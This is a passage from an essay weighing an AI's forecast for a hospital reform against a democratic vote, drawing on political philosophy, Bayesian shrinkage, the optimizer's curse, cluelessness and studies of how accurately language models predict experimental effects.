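The political philosopher Leo Strauss used a version of the objection against relativists about values, including Kelsen. *Natural Right and History* (Strauss 1953) describes liberals who are relieved that nobody can know what is really good, because they think this obliges us to tolerate every opinion about it. But the claim that we ought to be tolerant is itself a claim about what is good. If the liberals know it is true, people can know something about what is good. If they don't, tolerance is only one preference among others, and intolerance is "equal in dignity to tolerance".

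This part of the argument is strong, but the next part is weaker. Strauss says that people can't in practice treat all choices as equal, so they will end up admiring whichever choices people make most resolutely. He calls liberal relativism "a seminary of intolerance" because he thinks resolute decision is closer to intolerance than to tolerance. He gives little evidence for this prediction about how relativists will behave. It also doesn't follow from what he has just said, because a doubt that gives no support to tolerance gives none to intolerance either.

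*Natural Right and History* mentions Kelsen only in a footnote, where Strauss quotes a 1925 passage saying that despotisms have legal orders too, and wonders why Kelsen left it out of the English translation. The book can nevertheless be read in part as a reply to Kelsen, according to *Hans Kelsen, Leo Strauss, and the Crisis of American Democracy* (2026). Kelsen responded in 1955 that the English book was not a mere translation, and that he still thought autocracies could have law. He answered the charge of nihilism by saying that values can bind us even if they come from human minds rather than from some absolute reality. He thought relativism was the more demanding view, because a relativist has to take responsibility for her moral choices and can't say that she is just following orders from above.

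Kelsen's best answer to the symmetry objection is that his case for democracy rested on more than doubt. He used doubt as an undercutting reason, to reject a ruler's claim to know the absolute good, and based his positive argument for majority rule on freedom.

Strauss could then ask why a relativist should value freedom more than order. Kelsen had no proof and did not claim one. He thought even the choice between relativism and absolutism was personal. Baume and Ragazzoni report that he explained his own choice by saying that he was a scientist and that science needs freedom and tolerance. So his argument should persuade people who already care about freedom, but it is less likely to persuade those who care more about something else. Oppenheim (1950), in *Relativism, Absolutism, and Democracy*, counts Thomas Hobbes as a relativist about ethics, citing his remark that "good" and "evil" are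 names for our appetites and aversions. Yet Hobbes, who wanted peace above all, defended an absolute sovereign.

### Disagreement about the procedure itself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from disagreement rather than ignorance. In *Law and Disagreement* he points out that people who think hard and argue in good faith still disagree about justice and which rights people have. He concludes that citizens or their representatives should settle these disagreements by debate and majority vote, and that judges should not strike down laws based on one contested view of rights.

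Christiano (2000), in *Waldron on law and disagreement*, replies that if people reasonably disagree about everything, they also reasonably disagree about Waldron's account of what makes a decision legitimate. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, sets the problem out as a conflict between three claims to which Waldron seems committed:

- Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis that is beyond reasonable objection.
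- No position about what fairness, justice or legitimacy requires is beyond reasonable objection.
- A majority decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair process of deliberation.

Together, the first two claims imply that no government is legitimate, which contradicts the third. In the hospital case, people disagree about whether A is better than D, and some also disagree about whether the voters should have the last word. If disagreement about the plans is a reason not to impose either without a vote, disagreement about voting looks like a reason not to impose a vote.

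Estlund reports that Waldron replied at a 1999 conference by separating the duty to obey the law from the state's permission to enforce it. People have a duty to obey only if someone can justify the law to them, but the state may enforce a majority decision even against those who reasonably reject majority rule. Estlund's answer seems decisive. If the state may coerce people who have reasonable objections, it could have enforced whatever laws are best from the start, without a vote.

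It would be better to deny that reasonable disagreement extends to everything. Estlund recommends this, although he sees that it means calling some sincere people unreasonable when they are neither crazy nor vicious. It creates a problem for Waldron in particular. As Christiano points out, if some of the disagreement that Waldron counts as reasonable is not, then he has not refuted those who say the same about disagreements over justice. A supporter of judicial review could say that the people who object to a certain right are unreasonable. Estlund adds that this would not automatically favour courts, because one might still reasonably doubt that judges apply the right standard better than a legislature does.

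Waldron also has a reason for voting that does not depend on disagreement. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) quotes him as saying that giving people's votes equal weight is a way of respecting them, and not just a convenient way to get them to act together. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron says that recognising someone's rights expresses some confidence in that person's capacity for moral thought. Confidence in citizens is a positive ground for letting them vote. One can dispute that ground, or ask whether respect for people really requires majority rule, but observing that nobody is certain of anything does not turn it into an argument against voting. Eisgruber thinks it is a mistake to infer from disagreement alone that a government must be neutral, and this argument does not rely on that inference.

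### Why not toss a coin?

People who support voting must believe that it has some merit besides fairness. Estlund asks why the country should not toss a coin if nobody can tell which plan is better and the vote is defended only as a fair way to choose. A coin favours no citizen over another, and it is quicker and cheaper than a referendum. Yet hardly anyone thinks a country should choose its laws this way, and Waldron agrees that it should not.

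Estlund thinks the missing merit is some tendency to reach good decisions. He points out that Waldron always describes a large and varied group of people who deliberate before they vote. Size, variety and deliberation don't make a procedure any fairer than a coin toss, but they plausibly make a wise decision more likely. This answer is awkward for someone who defends plan D out of humility, because she began by saying that nobody can tell which plan would have better results, and she now relies on voters to pick the better plan more often than chance would.

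Waldron has a different answer. He compares majority rule with a lottery that draws one citizen's ballot at random and follows it. Both treat everyone equally, but majority rule gives each voter a greater chance of deciding the outcome. The mathematics bears him out. With *n* voters, the chance that the lottery draws a given person's ballot is 1/*n*. Under majority rule with an odd number of voters, a person's vote is decisive if the others split evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is

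C(*m*, *m*/2) / 2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* = *n* − 1

and C(*m*, *m*/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the *m* other voters. For 101 voters it comes to about 8%, compared with about 1% in the lottery.

Estlund accepts the calculation but doubts that it helps. He can't see why a greater chance of being decisive should matter if everyone's chance is equal anyway. Fairness does not explain it, since a coin toss seems fair even though it gives nobody any chance of being decisive. Equal respect does not explain it either. If a greater chance did matter, that would also be a reason to prefer tiny legislatures, whereas Waldron wants large ones. A member of an assembly of three has a 50% chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 8% in an assembly of 101.

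A simpler answer is that a vote, unlike a coin toss, depends on what people think. If most citizens think D is the better plan, a majority vote will select D, whereas a coin toss will select A half the time. One can value this without believing that the majority is usually right, just as one can think a patient should choose her own treatment without believing that she knows more medicine than her doctor. This seems to be the best reply to Estlund's challenge, and it also distinguishes voting from rule by an AI. But it is a claim about whose judgement should count, and it would be just as good if everybody knew exactly what each plan would do.

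### What the objection leaves alone

The symmetry objection has no force against a citizen who says, "People may well die because of Plan D, but the decision is ours, and nobody may take it away from us," because she makes no claim about which plan would have better results. Estlund remarks that theories that value democracy for giving everyone an equal role don't need the claim that democratic decisions are good ones, and he calls this an undeniable advantage, other things being equal. His own theory lacks this advantage because it includes some claim of that kind.

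The citizen has to be careful about how she supports her claim. Estlund suggests an "anti-boss principle", on which nobody has authority over others unless it is compatible with what those others could reasonably accept. This is a good reply to someone who argues that the AI should rule because it is right about hospitals. But if her only argument is that nobody can prove a right to rule, the outvoted minority can ask the majority to prove its own right, and she faces the same difficulty as Waldron. Her case is stronger if she appeals to respect, equality or freedom, because her opponents would then have to argue about what those values require and how much they matter.

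The objection also does not show that the country should follow the AI. If the doubt is so complete that each plan has an even chance of being better, the expected results give no more reason to switch to A than to keep D. Strauss thought that giving up natural right had disastrous consequences, but he warned that "a wish is not a fact", and that the need for natural right does not prove that it exists. Similarly, a supporter of plan A who has refuted the humility defence still needs evidence that A would produce better results than D.

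The AI's estimate is some evidence of that, unless the doubt leaves it with no value as evidence, as the mix-up over the death records did. Usually people learn something less serious, such as that the AI's forecasts are often far off. A minister who had no view beforehand should then expect a benefit smaller than 1,000 lives, but still expect A to be better. How much smaller depends on how reliable the AI is and how sure she was of her prior.

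## Calculating how far doubt should move the estimate

Someone who scores 150 on an IQ test will probably score lower on a second one, because the average is 100, very few people have a true score of 150, and some of those who score 150 were lucky. The philosopher Toby Ord gives this example in a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which explains why the charity evaluator distrusts rough calculations of how much good a donation does. The best guess for the second score is between 100 and 150, and it is closer to 100 the more luck there is in the test. A minister can treat the AI's figure of 1,000 lives in the same way.

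### Weighing the estimate against the prior

Suppose that before the AI reports, the minister's best guess is that plans A and D are equally good, but she thinks the difference could easily be several hundred lives either way. A bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 500 describes this prior, giving about a two in three chance that the difference lies between −500 and +500. The AI then reports 1,000, with a standard error, which is the typical size of its mistakes. Assume its mistakes also follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low.

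Write *m* for the mean of the prior and *s* for its standard deviation, *x* for the AI's estimate and *e* for its standard error. For each possible true difference *t*, Bayes' rule multiplies how probable *t* seemed beforehand by how probable the AI's report would be if *t* were true. Leaving out constants, the product is

exp(−(*t* − *m*)² / 2*s*²) × exp(−(*x* − *t*)² / 2*e*²)

This is another bell curve. Its peak is at the value of *t* where the pull of the prior exactly balances the pull of the estimate:

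(*t* − *m*) / *s*² = (*x* − *t*) / *e*²

Solving for *t* gives the revised estimate:

revised estimate = (*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

The minister takes an average of her prior mean and the AI's figure, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the new curve is 1/√(1/*s*² + 1/*e*²), which is smaller than both *s* and *e*, so she ends up more certain than before. *Conjugate priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), lecture notes for an MIT course, gives the same formulas and points out that the revised estimate always lies between the prior mean and the new data. Statisticians call the estimate's movement away from the new data and towards the prior mean shrinkage.

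If the AI's standard error is 1,000, the prior has four times the weight of the estimate, because 1/500² is four times 1/1,000². The revised estimate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 lives, with a standard deviation of about 447. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has about 67% of its area above zero.

| AI's standard error | Weight on the AI's figure | Revised estimate | Chance that A is better |
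|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | +500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20% | +200 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 6% | +59 | 55% |

The earlier calculation with errors for each plan kept the curve centred on 1,000 however large the errors were. That is correct only for someone whose prior is so vague that it has almost no weight. With a more informative prior, doubt changes the estimate a lot. For example, a minister who thinks the AI's typical error is 2,000 lives should expect plan A to save 59 lives a year, far fewer than the AI reported.

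But the revised estimate of 59 still favours A, and it would do so however large the standard error became, because a weighted average of 0 and 1,000 can't be negative.

Doubt can even make a bigger claim count for less than a smaller one. GiveWell considers estimates whose typical error is as large as the estimate. In the hospital case, a claim of 1,000 lives with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 200, while a claim of 10,000 with an error of 10,000 shrinks to about 25. GiveWell uses this result against people who argue that a huge promised benefit must be worth pursuing even if the calculation behind it is almost certainly wrong. Ord objects that a bell curve is the wrong prior for the most extreme cases, and the result depends on the curve's thin tails. For a dispute over a few hundred or a few thousand deaths, a bell curve seems a reasonable approximation.

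### When the prior favours plan D

Now suppose that the minister begins with the view that A would probably cause 300 more deaths a year than D. Her prior mean is −300, and its standard deviation is still 500, so she gives D a 73% chance of being the better plan. The AI's estimate of 1,000 then leads to a revised estimate of +350 if its standard error is 500, −40 if it is 1,000, and −224 if it is 2,000. The sign changes where the two pulls cancel out:

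*e* = *s* × √(*x* / −*m*) = 500 × √(1,000 / 300) ≈ 913

The minister should expect A to be better if the AI's standard error is below 913, and D to be better if it is above that. The chance that D is better is 54% at a standard error of 1,000 and 68% at 2,000.

Here doubting the AI does lead to plan D. But as with the surgeons' advice, the reason for choosing D is the evidence that convinced the minister that A would lead to 300 deaths. That evidence might be the record of earlier votes, or what patients know about their own hospitals, and she has to let others examine it.

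She also has to be as humble about her prior as she is about the AI. If she widens the standard deviation around her prior of −300 from 500 to 1,000, an AI with a standard error of 1,000 moves her estimate to +350 instead of −40. The result depends on the ratio between the two uncertainties. With these figures, her estimate favours D only if the AI's standard error is more than about 1.83 times the standard deviation of her prior.

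This makes the symmetry objection precise. Suppose a general doubt, such as Friedman's doubt that anyone can predict how people will respond to a policy, doubles both the standard error of the AI's estimate and the standard deviation of the minister's prior, from 500 to 1,000. The weights don't change, so the revised estimate stays at +350. The chance that A is better falls from 84% to 69%. The minister should therefore be less confident, but a doubt that affects both sides in the same proportion doesn't change which plan she should expect to do better.

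The right prior is hard to choose. GiveWell explains that a prior requires a reference class, a group of similar cases whose average serves as the starting point, and that people can reasonably disagree about which group to use. Plan A could be grouped with hospital reorganisations, with reforms that nobody has tried in this country, or with plans recommended by an AI, and each group could have a different average. GiveWell's prior about charities is sceptical, because its staff have found that the more they look into an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they uncover. It also rejects the excuse that someone with only a weak prior can take a rough estimate more or less literally, since everyone has some experience of what similar actions achieve.

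### The best-looking of ten plans

So far the AI has compared only A and D. In practice a ministry would probably ask it to find the best plan it could, which adds another reason for doubt. Suppose the AI examines ten alternatives that are all exactly as good as D. Its estimate of how many more lives each plan would save than D has a standard error of 1,000 lives a year, and the errors are independent. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the AI recommends the plan with the highest. The largest of ten such errors is on average about 1.54 times the standard error, so the recommended plan will appear to save about 1,540 more lives a year than D when it saves no more. If the AI searched through a thousand such plans instead, the apparent gain would be about 3,240.

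*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the problem its name. The AI in this example is honest, and each of its estimates is as likely to be too low as too high. The exaggeration comes from choosing the estimate that looks best.

The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the rest. In Smith and Winkler's main example, a decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate out of three. If all three are equally good, the true value of the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard errors on average. If the true values are one standard error apart, the average shortfall is 0.54 standard errors (Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22, but corrected it in 2007), and she picks the best option 73% of the time. With a standard error of 1,000 lives, she would usually choose the best plan but would overstate the value of her choice by 540 lives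 on average.

An exaggerated estimate does not by itself give a defender of plan D a reason to ignore the AI's recommendation, because the recommended plan may still be a good choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains that the optimiser is too optimistic about the result but does not necessarily choose badly. In *Valuing Winners*, which analyses experiments that compare several treatments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) define regret as the value of the truly best option minus the true value of the option chosen. Regret therefore depends only on which option somebody picks, not on the size of the estimate. In the example of ten equal plans, the minister is disappointed by the result but loses nothing by adopting the winner, since it is as good as D.

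The result is worse if all ten plans would cause 300 more deaths than D. The best-looking one would still show an estimated gain of about 1,240 lives on average, but adopting it would lose 300. So the curse can lead a country into a bad decision, but it does so here because the alternatives are worse than D to begin with, which is the same assumption as the prior of −300.

The curse can also affect which option someone chooses when some estimates are rougher than others. GiveWell compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75, and most people would rightly pick the second. Suppose the AI estimates that plan A saves 1,000 lives, with a standard error of 500, and that plan B saves 1,200, with a standard error of 2,000. For a minister with a neutral prior, the estimate for A shrinks to 500 lives and the estimate for B to about 71.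 She would wrongly choose B if she went by the raw figures.

The minister can correct for this by applying the same formula to every plan before choosing. Suppose the true differences between the ten plans and D vary around zero with a standard deviation of 500, as the neutral prior assumes. The highest of the ten estimated differences will then average about 1,720 lives. Shrinking it to a fifth gives 344, which is also what the chosen plan really saves on average. Choosing a plan at random would gain nothing on average, so choosing by noisy estimates is worthwhile, provided the minister relies on the shrunken figure rather than the original. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the prior. If all ten plans were in fact equal to D, she would still expect to save about 300 lives after applying the formula, when the true gain would be zero.

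The curse is worse when the errors come from the model itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies policies that assign people to treatments, where analysts use the same predictive model to design the policy and to estimate how much better it would do. In its simulation of refugee resettlement, no way of matching refugees to cities could raise employment above what random assignment achieved, yet a standard method reported gains of around 60%, comparable to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugees. The optimiser picks the matches whose benefits the model overestimates most. If the form of the model is wrong, even unlimited data does not remove the error, and the model may still predict outcomes under the existing policy very accurately.

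Matching refugees by algorithm may still be useful despite this result. Bastani and colleagues report that after they shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the published figures developed estimates that do not rely on a model, and established real gains. These estimates use only cases in which past assignments happened to agree with the new policy. A country that has never tried plan A has no such cases, so an AI that recommends A has to rely on some model of how hospitals work. The minister should therefore increase the AI's standard error to allow for the chance that this model is wrong, which the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty may leave out.

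### Whether campaigns select plans in the same way

The voters also chose plan D from among rivals. Parties draft several plans and campaign on the ones that look good. If voters then choose the plan that seems likely to save the most lives, the campaign's estimate for it will tend to be too high for the same reason as the AI's.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show how this works for public projects. Roads and railways tend to cost more and deliver less than their planners forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that honest error could cause this, although Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, argued that it could not. If forecasts are right on average, but governments are more likely to build projects with more favourable forecasts, the projects they build will disappoint on average. This holds even if the forecasts have only some influence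 on the choice. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that planners sometimes deceive people, but disappointing results alone do not show deception.

They also reject the conclusion that such forecasts are useless. Taking 461 projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021, they treated the official benefits and costs as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then looked best. These projects did much better than a random selection, even when the errors were large. This gives some reason to think that both the AI and the voters could choose better than chance despite errors in their estimates.

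How far the curse applies to elections depends on how people vote. If D won because its sponsor was likeable, or because it kept a hospital open in a marginal seat, then voters did not select it for its expected death rate. That would weaken the curse, but it would also leave less reason to think that D was a good plan. If voters did compare expected deaths, D's victory is some evidence for D, and the campaign's figures for it are too optimistic. If voters picked the best-looking of five equally good plans, and the estimates had a typical error of 1,000 lives, the campaign would overstate D's benefit by about 1,160 lives on average.

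It would be unfair to shrink the AI's figure and leave the campaign's alone. The two errors might also be connected. If the AI uses the same ministry forecasts that led voters to choose D, its forecast for D will probably be too favourable, and it will understate A's advantage by the same amount. This does not happen if the AI makes a separate forecast for D, so anyone correcting its estimate for selection needs to know which forecast it used.

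### Doubt too deep for a single probability

All these calculations require the minister to put numbers on her prior and on the AI's error. She might reply that any number she wrote down would be invented. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer’s curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) defends this kind of reply, arguing that it is a mistake to understand all uncertainty in terms of precise probabilities.

The principle of indifference is an old proposal for people with no evidence. It requires someone to give possibilities equal probabilities when her evidence favours none of them. It works well for a coin she knows nothing about, but in other cases the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines someone taking a book of unknown colour from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half.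 If each colour is a separate possibility, red gets a much smaller probability. Similarly, "A is better" and "D is better" get one half each, but splitting the second into "D is better because of the surgeons" and "D is better for some other reason" leaves A with one third.

Greaves thinks philosophers have been too quick to abandon the principle entirely. In her example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But for every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves warns that these effects will almost certainly not cancel out in reality, because the sum of many random steps tends to get further from zero as steps are added, but their contributions to the expected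 value do cancel. Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness. A hospital plan must also have countless effects like these, and the minister can leave them out when she compares A and D.

Greaves calls a case complex cluelessness when there are reasons to think that one option has much better indirect effects, other reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is paying for bednets to prevent malaria. Preventing a child's death affects population size for decades, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. She thinks large government decisions, such as whether to raise taxes to spend more on healthcare, often have the same structure. Plan A might give surgeons more practice by concentrating operations in a few large hospitals, but it might also drive doctors out of rural areas over the next twenty years.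 Unlike the stories about the dictator, these two considerations are not mirror images of each other. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require the minister to settle on 50-50 just because the arguments are inconclusive.

One way to represent this state of mind is with imprecise probabilities. The minister uses every set of probabilities that her evidence doesn't rule out, instead of just one. Suppose she trusts the AI's standard error of 1,000 and accepts a prior standard deviation of 500, but can narrow down her prior mean only to between −750 and +875. The formula then gives her a range of revised estimates from −400 to +900.

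Greaves considers three rules for choosing in this situation:

- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities. D does better at −400 and A does better at +900, so either choice is permissible.
- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option does better on any of the sets. Neither plan passes.
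- On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either plan is permissible.

Greaves finds the last of these the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable, though she calls her exploration preliminary. Others have used the liberal rule, which Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* discusses as the maximality rule. The choice of rule makes little difference to the dispute between A and D, because all three treat the two plans alike.

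Under the liberal rule, a minister who cared only about deaths could keep D if the interval ran from −400 to +900, whereas keeping D would be a mistake if she had a single revised estimate of +200. But she could also adopt A, so she can't use the interval to tell a minister who prefers A that he is wrong. Supporters of A could cite the middle of the interval, +250, only if values near the middle were more probable than others or probability were spread evenly over the interval, and the minister has just denied that she has any such information. If further evidence narrowed the interval to between +50 and +900, all three rules would require her to choose A, and if it narrowed to between −400 and −50, they would require her to choose D.

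This kind of doubt may also be less common, or less important, than it seems. Greaves takes seriously the view that a rational person settles on some probabilities and acts on them. She points out that people choose jobs and degree courses under the same conditions without being paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), however, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, more choices may be like this one, but that does not make any of them favour the voters' plan.

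### From one decision to a hundred

A standing procedure is different, because small advantages can add up over many decisions. Take the AI in the last row of the table, which has only a 55% chance of having the better plan. Suppose a country lets it decide 100 equally important questions, and that its chance of beating the voters on each one doesn't depend on how it did on the others. The number of questions on which it does better then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of about 5. It has about an 82% chance of doing better on at least 51 questions, which is a majority. With 1,000 questions, its chance of doing better on a majority would be over 99.9%.

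This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that one possible flaw in the AI's method affects every question. There is a 55% chance that the method is sound and the AI does better than the voters every time, and a 45% chance that it is flawed and the AI does worse every time. The AI still has a 55% chance of doing better on any single question, and the expected number of questions on which it does better is still 55. But its chance of doing better on most of them is now also 55%, and adding more questions does not raise it.

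The flaw can have a similar effect without deciding every question. Suppose the AI would beat the voters on 65% of questions if its model of human behaviour is roughly right and on only 45% if it isn't, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is again 55%. The chance that the AI does better on most of 100 questions is about 57%, much closer to the figure for one decisive flaw than to the figure for independence.

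The same distinction matters if the ministry consults several AI systems about one plan. Suppose four systems each have a standard error of 1,000, and their estimates average 1,000 lives. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 500, and the minister with a neutral prior should raise her estimate from +200 to +500. If all four learned from the same faulty hospital records and make the same mistake, the other three add no information and she should stay at +200. GiveWell applies this point to lines of argument in general, and puts much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated analyses support.

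Shared errors are therefore a better reason for caution about handing over power than the mere possibility that the AI is wrong. They still don't favour the voters by themselves. The AI's expected number of successes is the same whether its errors are independent or come from a single flaw, but a single flaw makes a long run of failures more likely. How much that risk should count depends partly on whether a long run of failures does more harm than a long run of successes does good. Voters who all watch the same news can share a flaw too, so keeping the decisions with them carries a similar risk.

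## Comparing the evidence for AI estimates and for democratic decisions

If a doubt makes the minister's prior and the AI's figure uncertain in the same proportion, her best guess about plan A doesn't change. But in practice a doubt might count more against one side. To find out, she needs evidence of how far off AI estimates of this kind have been and how well democratic decisions have turned out. She also has to ask whether that evidence comes from decisions like hers.

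### How well AI predicts the results of experiments

Counterfactual estimates are easiest to check against randomised experiments, because the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the treatment. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

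A high correlation shows that GPT-4 ranked the effects well, but not that it got their size right, because doubling every estimate would not change the correlation. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. The correlation was also lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), though pooled expert forecasts did no better.

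Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. Economists often register a detailed plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave these plans to six language models, without internet access, and asked them to predict numerical results, such as how much a pricing scheme would change the chance that a shop visitor buys something. She scored each model only on papers that came out after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, was scored on 862 questions from 21 papers and had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of the outcome among the people in the experiment.

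The average error was larger, at 0.098, and a few papers account for much of it. Taking the square root of the mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, one can compare Astra with simpler methods on the same 21 papers:

| Method | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Predict no effect every time | 0.20 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.17 |
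| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 |

Astra's modest lead understates its accuracy, because part of its error comes from the experiments, which measure effects imperfectly. On the questions where Vivalt could remove that part, Astra's typical error falls to 0.12, while the error from always predicting no effect stays at about 0.20.

Vivalt also gives some idea of how much to shrink an AI's forecast. When Astra's forecast was higher by 1 unit, the reported effect was higher by about 0.86 units on average. If the hospital estimate came from the same kind of question, the minister would need to take off only about a seventh of it, much less than the 80% she took off when the AI's standard error was 1,000 lives. Vivalt's prompt asked for an average over the possible results, so Astra's answers already allowed for much of its uncertainty. A minister given such a forecast should be careful not to allow for that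 uncertainty twice.

But whether an error of 0.053 is small depends on the decision. Suppose the country's hospitals admit 6 million people a year and 60,000 of them, or 1%, die there. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.1 here. Saving 1,000 lives would lower the death rate by 0.017 percentage points, or about 0.0017 standard deviations. Astra's median error is about 30 times as large.

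Astra's forecast of hospital deaths would probably be off by typically less than 30,000, because no sensible forecaster makes errors that large about something so rare. But the minister can't tell from a median over shop purchases and other economic outcomes whether Astra can distinguish a plan that saves 1,000 lives from one that causes 1,000 deaths. Vivalt's sample also contains relatively few treatments that made things worse, so it is weak evidence that Astra would recognise a harmful one.

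*Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026), a benchmark that asks language models how strongly one variable affects another, advises against using them for numerical causal estimates in real healthcare decisions. It appeared before Astra, and Vivalt's results give some reason to expect newer models to do better, but those results don't show that the advice is out of date for hospitals.

### Predicting what follows and estimating what a policy causes

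Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute that found AI models have probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of forecasting events. Judging a hospital plan requires more than a forecast, even if a minister might reasonably expect a system that forecasts well to be good at judging plans too.

Suppose that governments tend to reorganise hospitals after an unusually bad year. Deaths reach 64,000 in a severe flu season, the government introduces a new plan, and the next year deaths fall to 60,000. An AI that had learned this pattern could forecast the 60,000 exactly. But if the flu would have passed anyway, and 60,000 people would also have died under the old system, the plan saved nobody. Anyone who attributed the fall of 4,000 to the plan would be wrong, even though the AI's forecast was correct.

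Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found a gap of this kind in practice. They used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries either saw one of eleven messages about climate change or were in a control group. Three language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies and behaviour. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, nearly matching the 23 to 24 points for ordinary regressions fitted to real answers. But their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions.

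Li and Ji looked for the prompt that best predicted people in the control group, which is all a researcher could do before seeing any treated participants. That prompt made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. One cause seems to be that the models tied behaviour too closely to belief. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among real people but 0.39 in one model's simulations, so a message that changed the simulated people's beliefs was also likely to change their behaviour.

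The three models were small, cheap and much less capable than Astra, so the 9-point error doesn't show how current systems would perform. Choosing between forecasters is difficult whether the models are old or new. A ministry would be using the wrong test if it picked an AI for its record at predicting hospital deaths.

### From experiments to a national plan

Vivalt avoids this problem by testing estimates of effects directly, which she can do because researchers had run the experiments. Of the 39 papers she considered, 37 used some form of randomisation, but nobody will run a randomised trial of reorganising the whole country's hospitals.

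Success at predicting trials may not carry over to such a plan, partly because a trial leaves most of the world as it was. If twenty hospitals raise surgeons' pay, they can recruit good surgeons from other hospitals, and their death rates may fall. If every hospital raises pay, they can't all gain good surgeons this way, at least until the country trains more. An AI that failed to account for this could predict the trial perfectly and still be badly wrong about the national policy.

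The registered plans are also unusually clear. Vivalt found that models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions, and she warns that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. A plan that parliament amends and forty regional managers interpret is much vaguer.

A national plan's effect also depends on how its parts work together. For example, whether larger hospitals save lives may depend on how many ambulances a region has. *The AI interviewer* describes a 2025 study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The same article reports an accuracy of about 78% across 276 field experiments, the type of test that *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) set up.

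An AI's predictions about a policy are hard to mark if the policy was never tested in a randomised trial. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test in which language models and twelve people answered 40 questions about five changes to Weibo Annotations, a fact-checking scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo. They had to say whether each change would increase some kind of activity, decrease it or leave it stable. There was no control group, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the period before each change and used it to estimate what would have happened without the change. They counted any difference of up to 20% as stable. A forecaster could therefore be marked wrong because the statistical model was wrong. The 40 questions also concern only five changes, so they are far from being 40 independent tests.

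An AI also has less evidence to use when no experiments exist. According to *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), a common explanation for language models' mistakes about cause and effect is that they rely heavily on what they learned in training instead of reasoning from the evidence they are given. If so, an AI's conclusions about hospital reorganisations may mostly repeat the published literature, including any mistakes that researchers share.

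The trial record is still relevant. Researchers can test a bonus for surgeons, and an AI that accurately predicts the results of bonus schemes deserves some trust about that part of plan A. The minister should give the whole plan a larger standard error than the trials suggest, but no study shows how much larger it should be.

### What researchers have found about democracy

Democracy also has a track record. The best-known recent study of it, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), follows 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period that included 122 moves to democracy and 71 reversals. Comparing countries before and after they became democratic would be misleading for the same reason as in the flu example. GDP tends to dip before a country democratises, and some of the recovery would have happened under any government.

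Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this by including each country's recent GDP in their model:

*y*<sub>ct</sub> = *βD*<sub>ct</sub> + *γ*<sub>1</sub>*y*<sub>c,t−1</sub> + … + *γ*<sub>4</sub>*y*<sub>c,t−4</sub> + *α*<sub>c</sub> + *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *ε*<sub>ct</sub>

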